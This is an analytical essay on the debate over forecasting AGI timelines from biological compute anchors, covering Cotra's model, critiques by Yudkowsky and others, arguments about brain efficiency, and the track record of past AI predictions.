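Carl Shulman, who researches the long-run effects of AI, defended Cotra's emphasis on compute on different grounds in a comment under *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He wrote that AI progress has mostly come from compute, human research effort and the passage of time. Compute has grown by many orders of magnitude and research labour by only a few, so hardware explains more of the progress under plausible ways of dividing the credit. He argued that a forecast built on inputs should use all three but give compute the most weight, because it has changed the most.

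Chip-making shows a similar imbalance. In *Carl Shulman*, a later discussion with Shulman, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cited annual growth of 35% in transistor density and 7% in the number of researchers needed to sustain that growth. At those rates, density doubles every 2.3 years and the workforce every ten. Shulman put the ratio at four to five doublings of compute for each doubling of labour.

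Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected that this compares the wrong quantities. She argued that labour determines how fast algorithms improve, so they get better every year even if the number of researchers stays constant, and slow growth in the workforce does not imply slow growth in knowledge. Shulman accepted that if labour and compute had risen exactly together, no one could tell from the historical record which mattered more, but he pointed to experiments that pair old software with new hardware and vice versa.

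Paul Christiano had commissioned one such experiment in chess, comparing Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer championship, with a much later engine, Stockfish 8. Modern algorithms would have won that championship with about 50 times less spending on compute than the winner's. Modern hardware would have cut the cost by far more than a factor of a thousand, so hardware contributed more on this measure. But if the target is the standard of play in 2015, software looks far more important, because the old program could not reach that standard with any practical amount of computing power. The relative importance of hardware and software therefore depends on the level of performance chosen, and in 2020 no existing program had achieved human-level AI.

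Mark Xu, another participant, suggested a way to reconcile the two results. Each algorithm improves with more compute over some range, after which extra compute helps little. New algorithms mostly extend that range. If researchers usually find the next algorithm soon after the hardware for it exists, then compute determines the pace of progress, even though the old algorithms could never have achieved the same results. Kosoy thought this could justify using biological figures as upper bounds, provided that people can find algorithms as good as the brain's. She did not see how it could justify Cotra's neural-network anchors, which depend on 2020 algorithms continuing to improve as they are scaled up to the size of a brain.

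Shulman's argument supports building a forecast around compute, since a model of change should give weight to whatever changes fastest. But it provides little evidence about the height of the R line, and Yudkowsky never denied that C was growing quickly.

### Whether the brain is an efficient computer

If brains waste most of their computation, engineers could build a mind with much less, and a brain-based estimate would be too high. Yudkowsky is sure this is possible in principle. As evidence, he claims the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature, because neurons have to pump thousands of ions back across their membranes before they can fire again. ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's fuel, is close to perfectly efficient, but evolution has had more than 1.5 billion years to refine it. Neurons are younger,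 and the brain's "software" for general intelligence is younger still, so he expects that software to achieve less than 1% of what is theoretically possible.

Cannell reached the opposite conclusion about the hardware in *Brain Efficiency* (2022). The limit in question is Landauer's, the least energy that can erase one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, E is about 3×10⁻²¹ joules. Cannell points out that a switch using this minimum energy would be useless, because it would give the wrong answer half the time. He also thinks a synapse does much more than flip a bit. It multiplies an incoming signal by a stored strength, and the more precise synapses do this to roughly 8 bits. An analogue device gets its precision by averaging many noisy charge carriers, which in the brain are ions, and 8 bits of precision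 requires about 100,000 of them.

The two sides disagree less about the physics than they appear to. Half a million times Landauer's limit is about 1.5×10⁻¹⁵ joules. Cannell allows about 1.6×10⁻²⁰ joules for each carrier, so his minimum for one 8-bit multiplication is 1.6×10⁻¹⁵ joules, almost the same. An event that uses far more energy than a one-bit operation needs is therefore close to the minimum if it is an 8-bit multiplication. For the whole brain, he estimates a minimum of 0.1 to 1 watt for the synapses and about 1 watt for reliable signalling along the wiring. He puts the brain's actual budget at 10 watts and concludes that it is within about one order of magnitude of the limit for something its size. Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* similarly suggests that axons, the long fibres that carry signals between neurons, may be at or near their physical limit.

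*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes Cannell's conclusion. Cannell's calculation assumes that wires lose energy with every signal, as ordinary wires do, but thermodynamics does not require this loss. Superconducting wires could avoid most of it, though Cannell considers them impractical for now. In the discussion of the post, he agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation", but he denied that his broader argument needed a stronger claim.

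Yudkowsky's other argument is that the brain's slowness must make some tasks take far more computation on a brain than on a chip. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, and neuroscientists have a rule of thumb that anything the brain does at the speed of perception must take no more than about 100 consecutive steps. A computer can perform a billion consecutive steps every second. A fast serial machine can imitate 1,000 parallel operations by doing them one after another, but 1,000 slow processors cannot in general divide up 1,000 steps that each depend on the last. He compares the brain to a computer that runs at 100 cycles a second and needs a billion processors to run a spreadsheet program. The enormous amount of computation it used would not show that spreadsheets are intrinsically hard to compute.

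Cannell thinks this leaves out the time and energy needed to fetch data. A processor that works through one instruction at a time has to wait for memory, and moving bits over a distance uses energy. The brain avoids most of this because each synapse both stores a value and computes with it. With a fixed supply of energy, a machine can have a large memory that runs slowly or a small one that runs fast, and Cannell argues that a learning machine does better with the large one. By his estimate, a brain running a million times faster would need about 10 megawatts. He also calculates that a 2021 graphics chip (GPU) performed about as many operations per second as a brain but had less than a thousandth of the memory. Holding one brain-sized network would take about 1,000 GPUs, and together they could run 1,000 copies of it at once.

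So the date at which computers "match the brain" depends on what one counts, and in this case the choice changes the estimate by a factor of a thousand. Another older estimate, AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*, counted communication instead of arithmetic. TEPS measures how quickly a computer can pass information around internally. The estimate put the brain at 1.8×10¹³ to 6.4×10¹⁴ TEPS, within an order of magnitude above the supercomputers of the time.

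A commenter under *Brain Efficiency* gave an example of how Yudkowsky's point could still hold. If a computer has only two clock ticks to find the sine of a number, it has to look up the answer in a giant stored table. With 200 ticks, a short program can calculate the answer using almost no memory. The brain always has few steps in which to respond, so it may rely on the equivalent of giant tables where a faster machine would not. Cannell regards the success of deep learning as evidence against this, since neural networks trained on images develop features like those in the visual cortex. That similarity is some evidence that both have found a good solution for highly parallel hardware, but it can't rule out a better one for other kinds of machines.

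The brain could have efficient hardware and still run inefficient algorithms. Cannell's post does not address the efficiency of the algorithms that people learn and use, which is close to what Yudkowsky means by the brain's software. Yudkowsky infers what somebody will build from what is possible in principle, but the first human-level AI may be far from the optimum. Karnofsky would not bet on AGI arriving in the coming decades with software well over 100 times as efficient as the brain's. Cannell agrees that knowledge is what is missing. He wrote that if people knew the brain's remaining secrets, they could train a brain-sized model on about 1,000 GPUs in roughly a month for about $1 million. If so, a builder's knowledge could matter far more than any plausible correction for the brain's energy use.

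### Short timelines from biology

Later in 2022, Cannell used brains to argue for a much earlier date than Cotra's, with about a 75% chance of AGI by 2032. He measured brains and neural networks by the computation they perform while learning, which is the number of operations per step multiplied by the number of steps. He estimated 10¹⁷ operations for a honeybee, 2×10²¹ for a cat, 2×10²² for a raven, 3×10²³ for GPT-3 and 10²⁵ for a human. Ranking animals and AI systems by this measure also seemed to rank them roughly by ability. By extending the trend in training runs, he projected that AI would reach the human figure between 2026 and 2032.

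This is close to Cotra's lifetime anchor without her extra factor of a thousand. She gave that anchor little weight. Cannell thought that nothing in the record of deep learning supported her longer horizon lengths, and that her formula, if applied to systems that already existed, would have predicted that human-like machine vision was far off.

Cannell uses his list of animals to estimate the gap between the brain line and the machine line, which Karnofsky's conditions leave open, but matching AI systems to animals is subjective. Cannell placed VPT, an OpenAI system that plays Minecraft, somewhere between a cat and a raven. He had first said it played about as well as trained humans, but after a researcher objected, he claimed only that it could craft diamond tools. The researcher still rated it well below a cat. A disagreement like this makes the dates less certain than the graph suggests,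 though one disputed animal does not refute a trend that spans many orders of magnitude.

### Averaging the anchors

Cotra did not rely on a single biological comparison, and it is tempting to think that six doubtful estimates must be better than one. Alexander's critic in the 2026 exchange explained when this is true by trying to estimate the number of car dealerships in the United States. This is a Fermi estimate, which multiplies several rough guesses to reach a quantity that nobody has looked up. The critic guessed that 300 million people each buy a car every five years, that a purchase takes two hours of a salesperson's time, and that a dealership employs ten salespeople who each work 2,000 hours a year:

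(300,000,000 ÷ 5) × 2 ÷ (10 × 2,000) = 6,000

If five guesses are each off by about a factor of two and the errors are independent, some of the errors cancel, and the answer is typically off by a factor of 2^√5, or about 4.7. The true number of dealerships is about 60,000, so the critic's estimate was off by a factor of ten. The critic assumed too many salespeople per dealership, too little time per customer, and staff who are busy all day. These errors all lowered the estimate, so they did not cancel.

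The same condition applies to averaging several estimates of one quantity. On a logarithmic scale, let each estimate equal the truth plus a shared error b and an error of its own, eᵢ. The average of n estimates is then wrong by

b + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) ÷ n

Averaging more estimates tends to cancel their individual errors, but it doesn't reduce an error they all share. It therefore helps only if each method would be about right apart from noise. Five of Cotra's six anchors use the same figure for the brain's speed, and all six assume that the computation in living things is a guide to the computation that AI needs. If that assumption makes every anchor a million times too high, their average will also be a million times too high. Yudkowsky makes much the same point about his joke law. He says a forecaster could find five ways to guess the IQ of the cleverest people, and three ways to guess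 the IQ needed to destroy the world, and still have "a load of nonsense".

Cotra weighted each hypothesis by how likely she thought it was, to represent her uncertainty rather than to average out noise. Combining the hypotheses this way widens the distribution, which is sensible if the truth probably lies near one of them. The critic accepts this use in principle, but takes the anchor based mostly on worms as a sign that Cotra's hypotheses had become disconnected from the subject.

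Alexander argued in defence that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, and that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor would barely change the result. If so, Cotra's central date depends mainly on that one hypothesis.

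## Whether new methods make biological estimates too late

Averaging the anchors cannot remove an error they all share, but a forecaster who knew the error's direction could correct for it. Yudkowsky thinks the error makes the forecast date too late. He argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that knowledge accumulates and is rarely lost, so a forecast based on today's best method will overstate the compute that AI will eventually need.

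Yudkowsky's example is a calculation that somebody posted online around 2006. The poster estimated that all the brains in evolutionary history had performed about 10⁴³ operations, and concluded that AGI was a long way off. Yudkowsky writes that he dismissed the figure at the time, although he did not know that gradient descent, now the standard way to train neural networks, would turn out to be the more efficient method. He reasoned that rerunning evolution would take an absurd amount of computation, and that its main attraction was that nobody had to understand minds to propose it. He expected people who understood minds a little better to find a method that needed less computation. He thinks a forecaster can foresee that a more efficient method will come, but not what it will be or when it will arrive.

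Researchers also have good reason to look for a new method. Yudkowsky compares them to shoppers, who buy where goods are cheapest and arrive soonest. Cotra's median forecast was thirty years after her report, which is a long time in such a busy field, and researchers had already changed how they used computers twice. Early chess programs searched through possible moves and needed little or no training. The statistical methods of the 2000s learned from large datasets, mostly without a long separate training phase. Deep learning then made that phase the main expense. In 2007 the leading entry for the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings, averaged the outputs of 107 models. An engineer today would train one larger model instead, but in 2007 there was no standard way to use much more computation to get better answers.

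Cotra's model allows for better methods through its term for algorithmic progress, as the character who speaks for Open Philanthropy points out. Yudkowsky answers that a steady halving of the computation required describes people doing the same thing more efficiently. If AGI arrives in 2040, he expects it to have been built by a method Cotra did not know how to use, rather than by running a faster version of a 2020 algorithm on a network of 3×10¹⁴ parameters.

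For readers who insist on using biology, he suggests tracking how the computation needed moves between two estimates, one based on evolution and one on a single brain. In 1960, researchers with unlimited computing power might have had to breed programs in an evolutionary tournament, using about 10⁴³ operations. He estimates that gradient descent has since lowered the requirement by about ten orders of magnitude, towards the much smaller brain figure, and that it will probably fall further. He admits that this only slightly improves the answer from a mistaken method.

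### Correcting an error in advance

Yudkowsky's claim can look like a breach of a rule that he has taught for years, conservation of expected evidence. The rule is that nobody can reasonably expect new evidence to move their beliefs in a particular direction on average. The blog post *Understanding Eliezer’s “Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction”* contains a short proof that he is applying the rule. Let H be a hypothesis and let w stand for each thing a person might learn. Then

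P(H) = sum over all w of P(w) × P(H | w)

A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later, weighted by their likelihood. Suppose she gives a 50% chance of AI before 2050. She also thinks there is a 60% chance that a method that needs much less compute will turn up by 2040. She would raise her estimate to 70% if it did and lower it to 40% if it didn't. Her estimate today should therefore be 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% = 58%, so she should raise it by eight points now rather than wait for the discovery.

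A comment under the post points out that a forecaster can expect most findings to shift an estimate the same way without making an error, as long as the rare exceptions would shift it far enough the other way. For example, a 95% chance of gaining one percentage point exactly balances a 5% chance of losing nineteen. So besides claiming that most discoveries make AI cheaper, Yudkowsky has to say how large the disappointments might be.

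The ratchet applies to methods that people know to work. Nobody forgets such a method, so the least computation known to be enough can only fall. But Cotra estimated the computation needed for a method that nobody had tried at the necessary scale, and learning more about an untried method can raise the estimate as easily as lower it. The roboticist Hans Moravec had this problem in 1988, when he used the brain's speed to forecast human-level AI for about 2010. The Open Philanthropy character points out that the ratchet argument, if applied in 1988, would have put AI even earlier than 2010. Researchers did find better methods in the following decades, but they also found that training a network takes far more computation than running it. Yudkowsky replies that his younger self did expect AI sooner, and that the right answer in 1988 was "I don't know". He grants that the criticism has some weight.

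### An upper bound from the expensive route

Cotra anticipated much of the argument about cheaper methods. In a passage that Karnofsky quotes in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, she writes that by the time a project can afford the route she describes, somebody may well have built transformative AI "through that route or any cheaper route". Her model covers only one of many paths, so she thought its probabilities should be too low if everything else in it were right. But other simplifications pushed them up. Some of her technical advisers still considered the results low, but she treated them as a rough central estimate.

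Karnofsky made the upper bound his main reason for valuing the report. In his Cold Takes post on bounding, he agrees with the critics that nobody is likely to build transformative AI the way the model pictures it, with enormous amounts of trial and error on long tasks. He expects narrow systems to make money first, attract funding and data, and gradually become broader, without any single decisive training run. The bound does not depend on which of these happens. Let R₁ be the cost of the brute-force route and R₂, R₃ and so on the costs of other routes that work. AI becomes affordable when available compute reaches the lowest of these costs, and

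min(R₁, R₂, R₃, …) ≤ R₁

So AI becomes affordable no later than the brute-force route does. Since R₁ is uncertain, the chance that some route is affordable by a given year is at least as high as the chance that the brute-force route is.

Cotra projects that by 2060 companies could afford training runs so large that Karnofsky describes the world as "swimming in compute". By 2100, they could afford as many computations as all animals in history have performed. Karnofsky combined these projections with informal judgements about what the model leaves out, and published both his own probabilities and the range he could sympathise with.

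| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Lowest he finds reasonable | Highest he finds reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 2060 | About 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 2100 | About two in three | One in three | 90% |

The inequality can support only the lower limits on Karnofsky's probabilities, because it does not limit how early a method needing less compute might appear. He gives other reasons for his upper limits. For example, he writes that transformative AI does not feel close, and that more than 75% by 2060 would be a lot of confidence about something forty years away. He would have put the probability by 2060 at 60–65%, but lowered it out of caution about bold claims. He and Cotra both recognised that the calculation could give dates that were too late, yet its result ended up near the middle of their distributions. Yudkowsky's complaint about the direction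 of the error has some force against treating it as a central estimate, even if the bound itself is sound.

Karnofsky also thinks Yudkowsky assumes, without arguing for it, that a new approach is likely to come soon. Neural networks have been serious contenders for most of the history of AI, and deep learning produced most of the breakthroughs in the decade before Karnofsky wrote. Earlier changes of method may have come more often because the field was making less progress. He considers a dramatically new approach quite possible but would not confidently expect one to dominate by 2040, even if AGI had arrived by then.

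### Whether the expensive route would work

R₁ bounds the compute needed only if brute force works with some amount of compute. Yudkowsky calls this assumption "not only tentative but probably false". He thinks Moravec mistakenly assumed that a certain amount of compute would produce a certain result, and that Cotra repeated the mistake. Karnofsky does not believe that the exact GPT design would produce transformative AI either, but he thinks something not too far from it is a strong contender, especially with decades of further work. He therefore rates a slightly modified version of the assumption "tentative and probably true". Neither of them had much evidence for his view in 2021.

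Rerunning evolution looks like a safer choice for R₁ because evolution did produce intelligence, but natural selection acted on whole organisms, and Cotra's total covers only their nervous systems. The blog post *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* includes everything else, atom by atom. It assumes 10²⁸ atoms per person, 10¹⁰ people, another factor of 10⁶ for other life and the environment, one operation per atom per second, and 10¹⁶ seconds. The product is 10⁶⁰ FLOP, although the post prints 10⁷⁰, and no foreseeable project could pay for either.

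Simulating every atom is surely excessive, but nobody knows how much detail a rerun of evolution needs. Copying everything evolution had to work with is the surest way to get intelligence, but it would take more computation than anyone can run. Simulations that use less computation leave things out, and we can only guess whether they would work. The blogger does not expect anyone to need 10⁶⁰ FLOP, because the human brain exists as an example to learn from, but concludes that people should be less certain about when AI will arrive.

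The bound also holds only if data and training environments keep pace with compute. Karnofsky concedes that both could take a very long time to assemble for some crucial tasks, and that models might never learn certain others by trial and error. He relies on people having several decades and strong commercial incentives to solve such problems. The commenter who had doubted that compute was the scarce input said that language researchers worried more that their benchmarks had little to do with real tasks. The commenter added that the field had gained hardly any new kinds of training data in ten years, apart from more unlabelled text.

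The defender who had estimated the cost of collecting data also thought that Cotra's model already accounts for this worry, in the 10% probability it gives to no amount of compute being enough. The defender attributed about half of that 10% to data and environments, and invited sceptics to raise that part to 25%, which would bring the total to 30%. With the other weights reduced in proportion, the chance of affordable transformative AI falls from 47% to about 37% by 2050, and from 78% to about 61% by 2100. This probably overstates the effect, since a shortage of data seems more likely to delay AI than to rule it out for the century. A method that needs less compute might also need less data, as people do.

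### The dilemma in the dialogue

Yudkowsky has trouble answering his own Open Philanthropy character on the upper bound. If brain-sized deep learning would work with roughly the calculated amount of computation, the calculation is a soft upper bound. He can then say that new methods will probably make its date too late, but he cannot call it uninformative. If instead people's ignorance about minds could mean that the true requirement is far above the calculated one, he has no grounds for saying that the calculation errs on the late side. He offers some support for this second possibility himself, noting that Cotra's proposal already requires ten trillion times as much computation as the single brain that earlier forecasters had used.

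This objection made him concede "some justice" and separate his verdict on the method from his view of the dates. The revised position is consistent. A stopped digital clock that reads 23:55 carries no information about the time, but somebody who sees daylight can still conclude from the daylight that the clock is fast. A method that ran late by its nature would be useful, because people could expect AI somewhat earlier than the date it gave.

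However, the ratchet argument was meant to persuade people who accept that Cotra's route would work. Once Yudkowsky denies that it would, his claim about dates rests only on his private view of the field. He restated his position in 2025 in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He wrote that his real message to Cotra had been that neither of them knew, and that he had said which way her estimate was wrong only because people who defend an estimate can fairly ask.

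Cotra's date could also be too late for reasons unrelated to new paradigms. In the same discussion, the researcher who defended compute-based forecasts said the error came mainly from leaving out how AI could speed up AI research before becoming transformative. Alexander attributes the error to her estimate of ordinary algorithmic progress. Either explanation would mean Yudkowsky was right that her date is too late, but would not support his argument for why.

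The character then argues that if Yudkowsky expects the next paradigm around 2040, AI has to come from deep learning until then, so Cotra's calculation should apply for those years. Yudkowsky replies that a fairly small improvement within deep learning could invalidate her figures if it cut costs much faster than she assumed, and that he never believed the figures anyway. He is now claiming that either deep learning will reach AGI soon or somebody will replace it before 2050, and that both cases give a date earlier than Cotra's. The claim fails only if deep learning stalls and nothing replaces it in time.

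### Two statements that time has tested

Yudkowsky suspected that if the exact GPT architecture were scaled up to Cotra's human-sized network, using the training techniques of the day, it would level off "not very far beyond the GPT-3 level". He wrote that it might behave like GPT-4, which did not exist yet, but not much better.

Nobody is known to have run this experiment. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and Cotra's central figure is about 1,700 times larger. The results developers do have count against him. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from runs that used a small fraction of the compute. Alexander writes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the scaling laws, the regular relations between compute and performance, have "mostly held". Later models went far beyond GPT-4, but their developers also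 changed the architecture, data and training, so the literal prediction remains untested. The expectation behind it, that the curve was about to flatten, looks wrong.

A year later he made a similar prediction that has held up better. In December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, he tweeted that scaling it up would probably not be enough for AGI and that progress would take "*surprisingly* long from here". He added that parents conceiving then might have a fair chance of seeing their child reach kindergarten, which a commenter in the 2025 discussion calculated would be in September 2028. Developers have since added a great deal besides scale.

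His example of a method that needs less computation was mixture-of-experts, which he described as training smaller networks in pieces and combining them. He wrote that he mostly did not expect it to go anywhere, and that he would otherwise not have drawn attention to it, because he did not want to help anyone build AI sooner. But Google announced in 2024 that its Gemini 1.5 model used the technique, and by the end of that year the Chinese company DeepSeek had built its V3 model around it. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them to process each word or word fragment.

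This helps his general argument more than it hurts his record as a forecaster. He picked a less compute-intensive method almost at random and doubted it, yet leading developers were using it within three years. It also weakened one of Cotra's assumptions, since V3 uses roughly 0.1 FLOP per parameter for each input, a tenth of her lowest value. But the modern technique differs from the one he imagined. Developers usually train all the experts together as one network, and a small component selects which of them to use at each step. This reduces the computation for each example but does little to reduce the number of examples, a reduction he had also hoped for. A term for algorithmic progress can easily account for that kind of saving.

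### Reasoning models as a test case

In 2024 developers found another way to use computation. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and its answers improve when it can write more steps. This computation is called test-time compute because it is used when someone runs the model rather than during training. Models learned to use it well largely through trial and error on problems such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

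Alexander accepts that test-time compute changed the trend, bending it upward around 2024 in the length of task that AI systems can complete, but he does not think it was the kind of insight Yudkowsky had in mind. He had taken Yudkowsky to be predicting something like the invention of the aeroplane, which nobody could have built in 1900 at any price but many people could build in 1920. He thinks the effect of test-time compute is too small to matter on a scale of many orders of magnitude, and it affected a quantity that Cotra was not measuring. He concludes that Yudkowsky's either-or claim was right because its other half came true and deep learning succeeded quickly. That conclusion is a little early, since nobody had built AGI when he wrote.

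His critic in the 2026 exchange thinks test-time compute is exactly what Yudkowsky was talking about. Each earlier generation of GPT used about a hundred times more training compute than the last, whereas GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times more than GPT-4, so much of the improvement must have come from something other than training compute. The critic admits that the change feels smaller than the arrival of the transformer, the network design behind all the GPT models, but argues that it altered how ability grows with compute, the relationship Cotra relied on. One reader answered that test-time compute had added roughly two years of progress at almost no cost but could not do much more, because long chains of reasoning soon cost more than hiring a person.

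The two sides agree on most of the facts, but they can go on disagreeing because nobody has defined "paradigm shift". Yudkowsky uses the term for the move from search programs to deep learning, but he also calls better mixture-of-experts methods a "relatively small paradigm shift", while placing them within deep learning. His supporters can therefore classify almost any advance as a paradigm shift, while Cotra's can classify it as algorithmic progress. This leaves Yudkowsky's claim open to his own complaint in the dialogue about theories with informal parameters that people adjust once they know the outcome.

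A better criterion would compare the old and new methods at the same level of ability, L:

g(L) = (compute the old method needs to reach L) ÷ (compute the new method needs to reach L)

The compute should include running the model for some agreed amount of use, or test-time compute would go uncounted. If g is about the same at every level, the new method multiplies the value of compute by a roughly constant factor, and a model like Cotra's can account for it. The new method would be a paradigm shift if g kept growing with L because the old method had levelled off, or if the new method delivered ten years' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress within two.

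Deep learning passes the first test, since the statistical methods of 2007 could not turn more compute into much better answers. Mixture-of-experts seems to fail both. Whether reasoning models pass the second test depends on what rate of progress counts as ordinary. Ten years of progress would be a gain of about 16 times at Cotra's assumed rate, but about 10,000 times at the nine-month halving time that Epoch AI later estimated. If test-time compute was worth two years of overall progress, and effective compute was growing about tenfold a year, as Alexander reports, the gain was around a hundredfold. That is more than ten years of progress at Cotra's rate but far less than ten years at Epoch AI's, so it counts as a shift only by Cotra's standard. There is therefore a good case both for the critic's claim that her model missed something important and for Alexander's claim that AI research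 did not change in kind.

The first test would be more decisive because it does not depend on an estimate of the usual pace. It would involve training a much larger model without reasoning training and seeing whether it ever reached the same scores. But a company has little reason to spend that much on a model it expects to be worse.

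## Earlier predictions and the thirty-year pattern

Yudkowsky also distrusts Cotra's date because people had tried this kind of calculation before. His dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* goes through the earlier attempts in order. He finds it suspicious that her median fell thirty years after her report, since he thinks AI forecasters say "thirty years" in every decade. The original forecasts support him less than the dialogue suggests.

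### The earlier dates

The dialogue opens with Moravec's 1988 forecast of strong AI for about 2010. The real Moravec, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University, compared the retina with computer vision programs and estimated that a computer would need about 10⁹ operations per second to detect edges and motion as the retina does. He scaled this up by the number of neurons to get 10¹³ for the whole brain. In *Mind Children*, he predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach this speed before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. He was right about the supercomputer. Yudkowsky dates such a machine to 2008, but Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) mentions a cluster of Macintoshes that Virginia Tech had already built for about $6 million.

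Sufficiently powerful hardware could arrive before AI does, however. *Mind Children* puts "human equivalence" forty years away, in 2028, though one reader thought this referred only to cheap hardware. It also predicts that robots will reason far better than people within fifty years. Paul Christiano read Moravec as predicting roughly 2010 to 2030, with wide margins. So 2010 was at most the early edge of the forecast. Yudkowsky replied that Moravec might have revised his argument by 1998, after watching the field for another ten years, but the forty-year figure was already in the 1988 book.

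The gap between 2010 and 2030 came from the assumption that AI would have to wait until computers as powerful as the brain cost about $1,000. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when real people were cheap and plentiful. Companies now spend far more than $20 million on training a single model, because they can run many copies of it. Moravec partly foresaw this. He described factories where computers perhaps a thousand times more powerful than a robot's own would do the learning, after which every robot would receive a copy of the result. However, he did not account for the cost of that training when he chose his date.

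By then he had also raised his estimate for the brain to 10¹⁴, because he now scaled up from the retina by volume. The higher estimate would have delayed his date, but computer prices had started to fall faster, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. In 2004 he still expected the $1,000 machine by about 2030. In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, he had predicted a robot with human intellect by 2040.

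Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, estimated that the brain performs 2×10¹⁶ operations per second, assuming 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second at each connection. In 2001 he expected a $1,000 computer to match that in 2023. He has long predicted that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, wrote in 2009 that the most likely single year for human-level AI was 2025 and that the average of his distribution was 2028. The estimate he gave in 2026 is still close to that.

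Somebody posted an estimate from evolution around 2006 that, as far as Yudkowsky remembers, came with no date. He does not name the poster and has forgotten the exact figure, so nobody can check the argument. Karnofsky suspected that the poster meant the estimate as an upper limit.

Yudkowsky's early prediction was bolder. In 1999, aged nineteen, he wrote that 2020 was "the most realistic estimate" for an AI that could improve itself to transcend human intelligence. He had also spray-painted "Singularity 2005" on a T-shirt. He counts his forecast among the failures, but refuses to conclude from his own mistake that nobody can do better.

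| Forecast | Estimate for the brain, operations per second | Date for human-level AI | Years ahead | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | About 2028 to 2038 | 40–50 | Open |
| Moravec, 1999 | 10¹⁴ | By 2040 | 41 | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | None given with the date | 2020 | 21 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil, about 2000 | 2×10¹⁶ | 2029 | About 30 | Open |
| Anonymous, about 2006 | 10⁴³ in total, for evolution | "Not any time soon" | None | No date to test |
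| Legg, 2009 | None given with the date | 2028 | 19 | Open |
| Cotra, 2020 | 10¹⁵ | About 2050 | 30 | Open |

Language models can already pass short versions of the Turing test, but Kurzweil meant a much harder version. Yudkowsky's own forecast is the only one in the table that has clearly failed.

### Platt's law

Yudkowsky attributes the thirty-year rule to the writer Charles Platt, and found it in a talk by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. In the talk, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He added that, according to Platt, AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the previous thirty years, and cited a private communication. Platt's remark is weaker than the rule, because people could have made such claims for thirty years without always choosing the same interval. Vinge himself said he would be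 surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is twelve to thirty-seven years ahead. According to Elon University's archive of predictions, Moravec gave a date of around 2040, forty-five years ahead, when Platt interviewed him for *Wired* in 1995.

The law, if true, would suggest that forecasters choose an interval that sounds reasonable and then find a calculation to match. Thirty years is soon enough to interest an audience and far enough away that nobody will check. Yudkowsky jokes that he had wondered which "tunable underdetermined parameters" had let Cotra's model produce the expected figure so exactly.

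Cotra could have tuned her model to produce a chosen median, though that doesn't show she did. At the rates in the worked example for the medium-horizon anchor, a compute requirement 4,000 times larger delays the date by only ten years. But her anchors differ by much more than that, so different weights could have produced almost any median from the late 2020s to the end of the century. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky denies that the analysis automatically leads to any particular median, since people who used it disagreed so widely.

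A better test is to watch what happens to the forecast as time passes. Let t be the year when somebody makes a forecast and Y the date they give. Platt's law requires

Y = t + 30

so the date moves back by a year every year. With a sound method and no surprises, Y stays put and the gap shrinks. The Open Philanthropy character says that Cotra's method would have pointed to about 2050 in earlier years too. Yudkowsky is unconvinced, because with a thousand trends to choose from, somebody looking back can always find one that fits. But Cotra's later behaviour is evidence against the law, at least in her case. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040, which cut the gap from thirty years to eighteen.

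Even a constant gap would not prove bias. Suppose AI has a 2.3% chance of arriving each year and nobody learns anything more about the timing. The median wait is then ln 2 ÷ 0.023, or about thirty years, and after thirty years without AI it is still about thirty years. Forecasters who kept saying "thirty years" would be reasoning correctly from very little information. But Cotra could not use this defence, because she claimed to have information about the timing.

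### What the collections of forecasts show

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. This was the most common range, though roughly two thirds of all the predictions fell outside it. Armstrong and Sotala called this weak evidence that experts prefer such dates.

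They also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 forecasters whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 had chosen a date within five years of their expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known result was that experts and non-experts had made almost identical predictions, which also resembled the 15 predictions that had already failed. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later found that the similarity between experts and non-experts came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. They had misread a column that recorded how people arrived at their predictions as a record of whether those people were experts. The resemblance to the failed predictions doesn't depend on that column, but 15 cases are too few to show much about how predictions are distributed.

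Matthew Barnett, a forecasting researcher, plotted past predictions collected by AI Impacts and drew a line for Platt's law through them. He thought the law held up well enough for something "half in jest". Karnofsky disagreed, because a trend line fitted to the points would have predicted a wait longer than thirty years. Barnett then ran the regression and found Karnofsky was right. However, ordinary regression squares each error, so a prediction 150 years from the line counts 225 times as much as one 10 years from it, and a few very late dates can pull the line upwards. When Barnett dropped every date after 2100, the fit looked tolerable and the median forecast was 25 years ahead.

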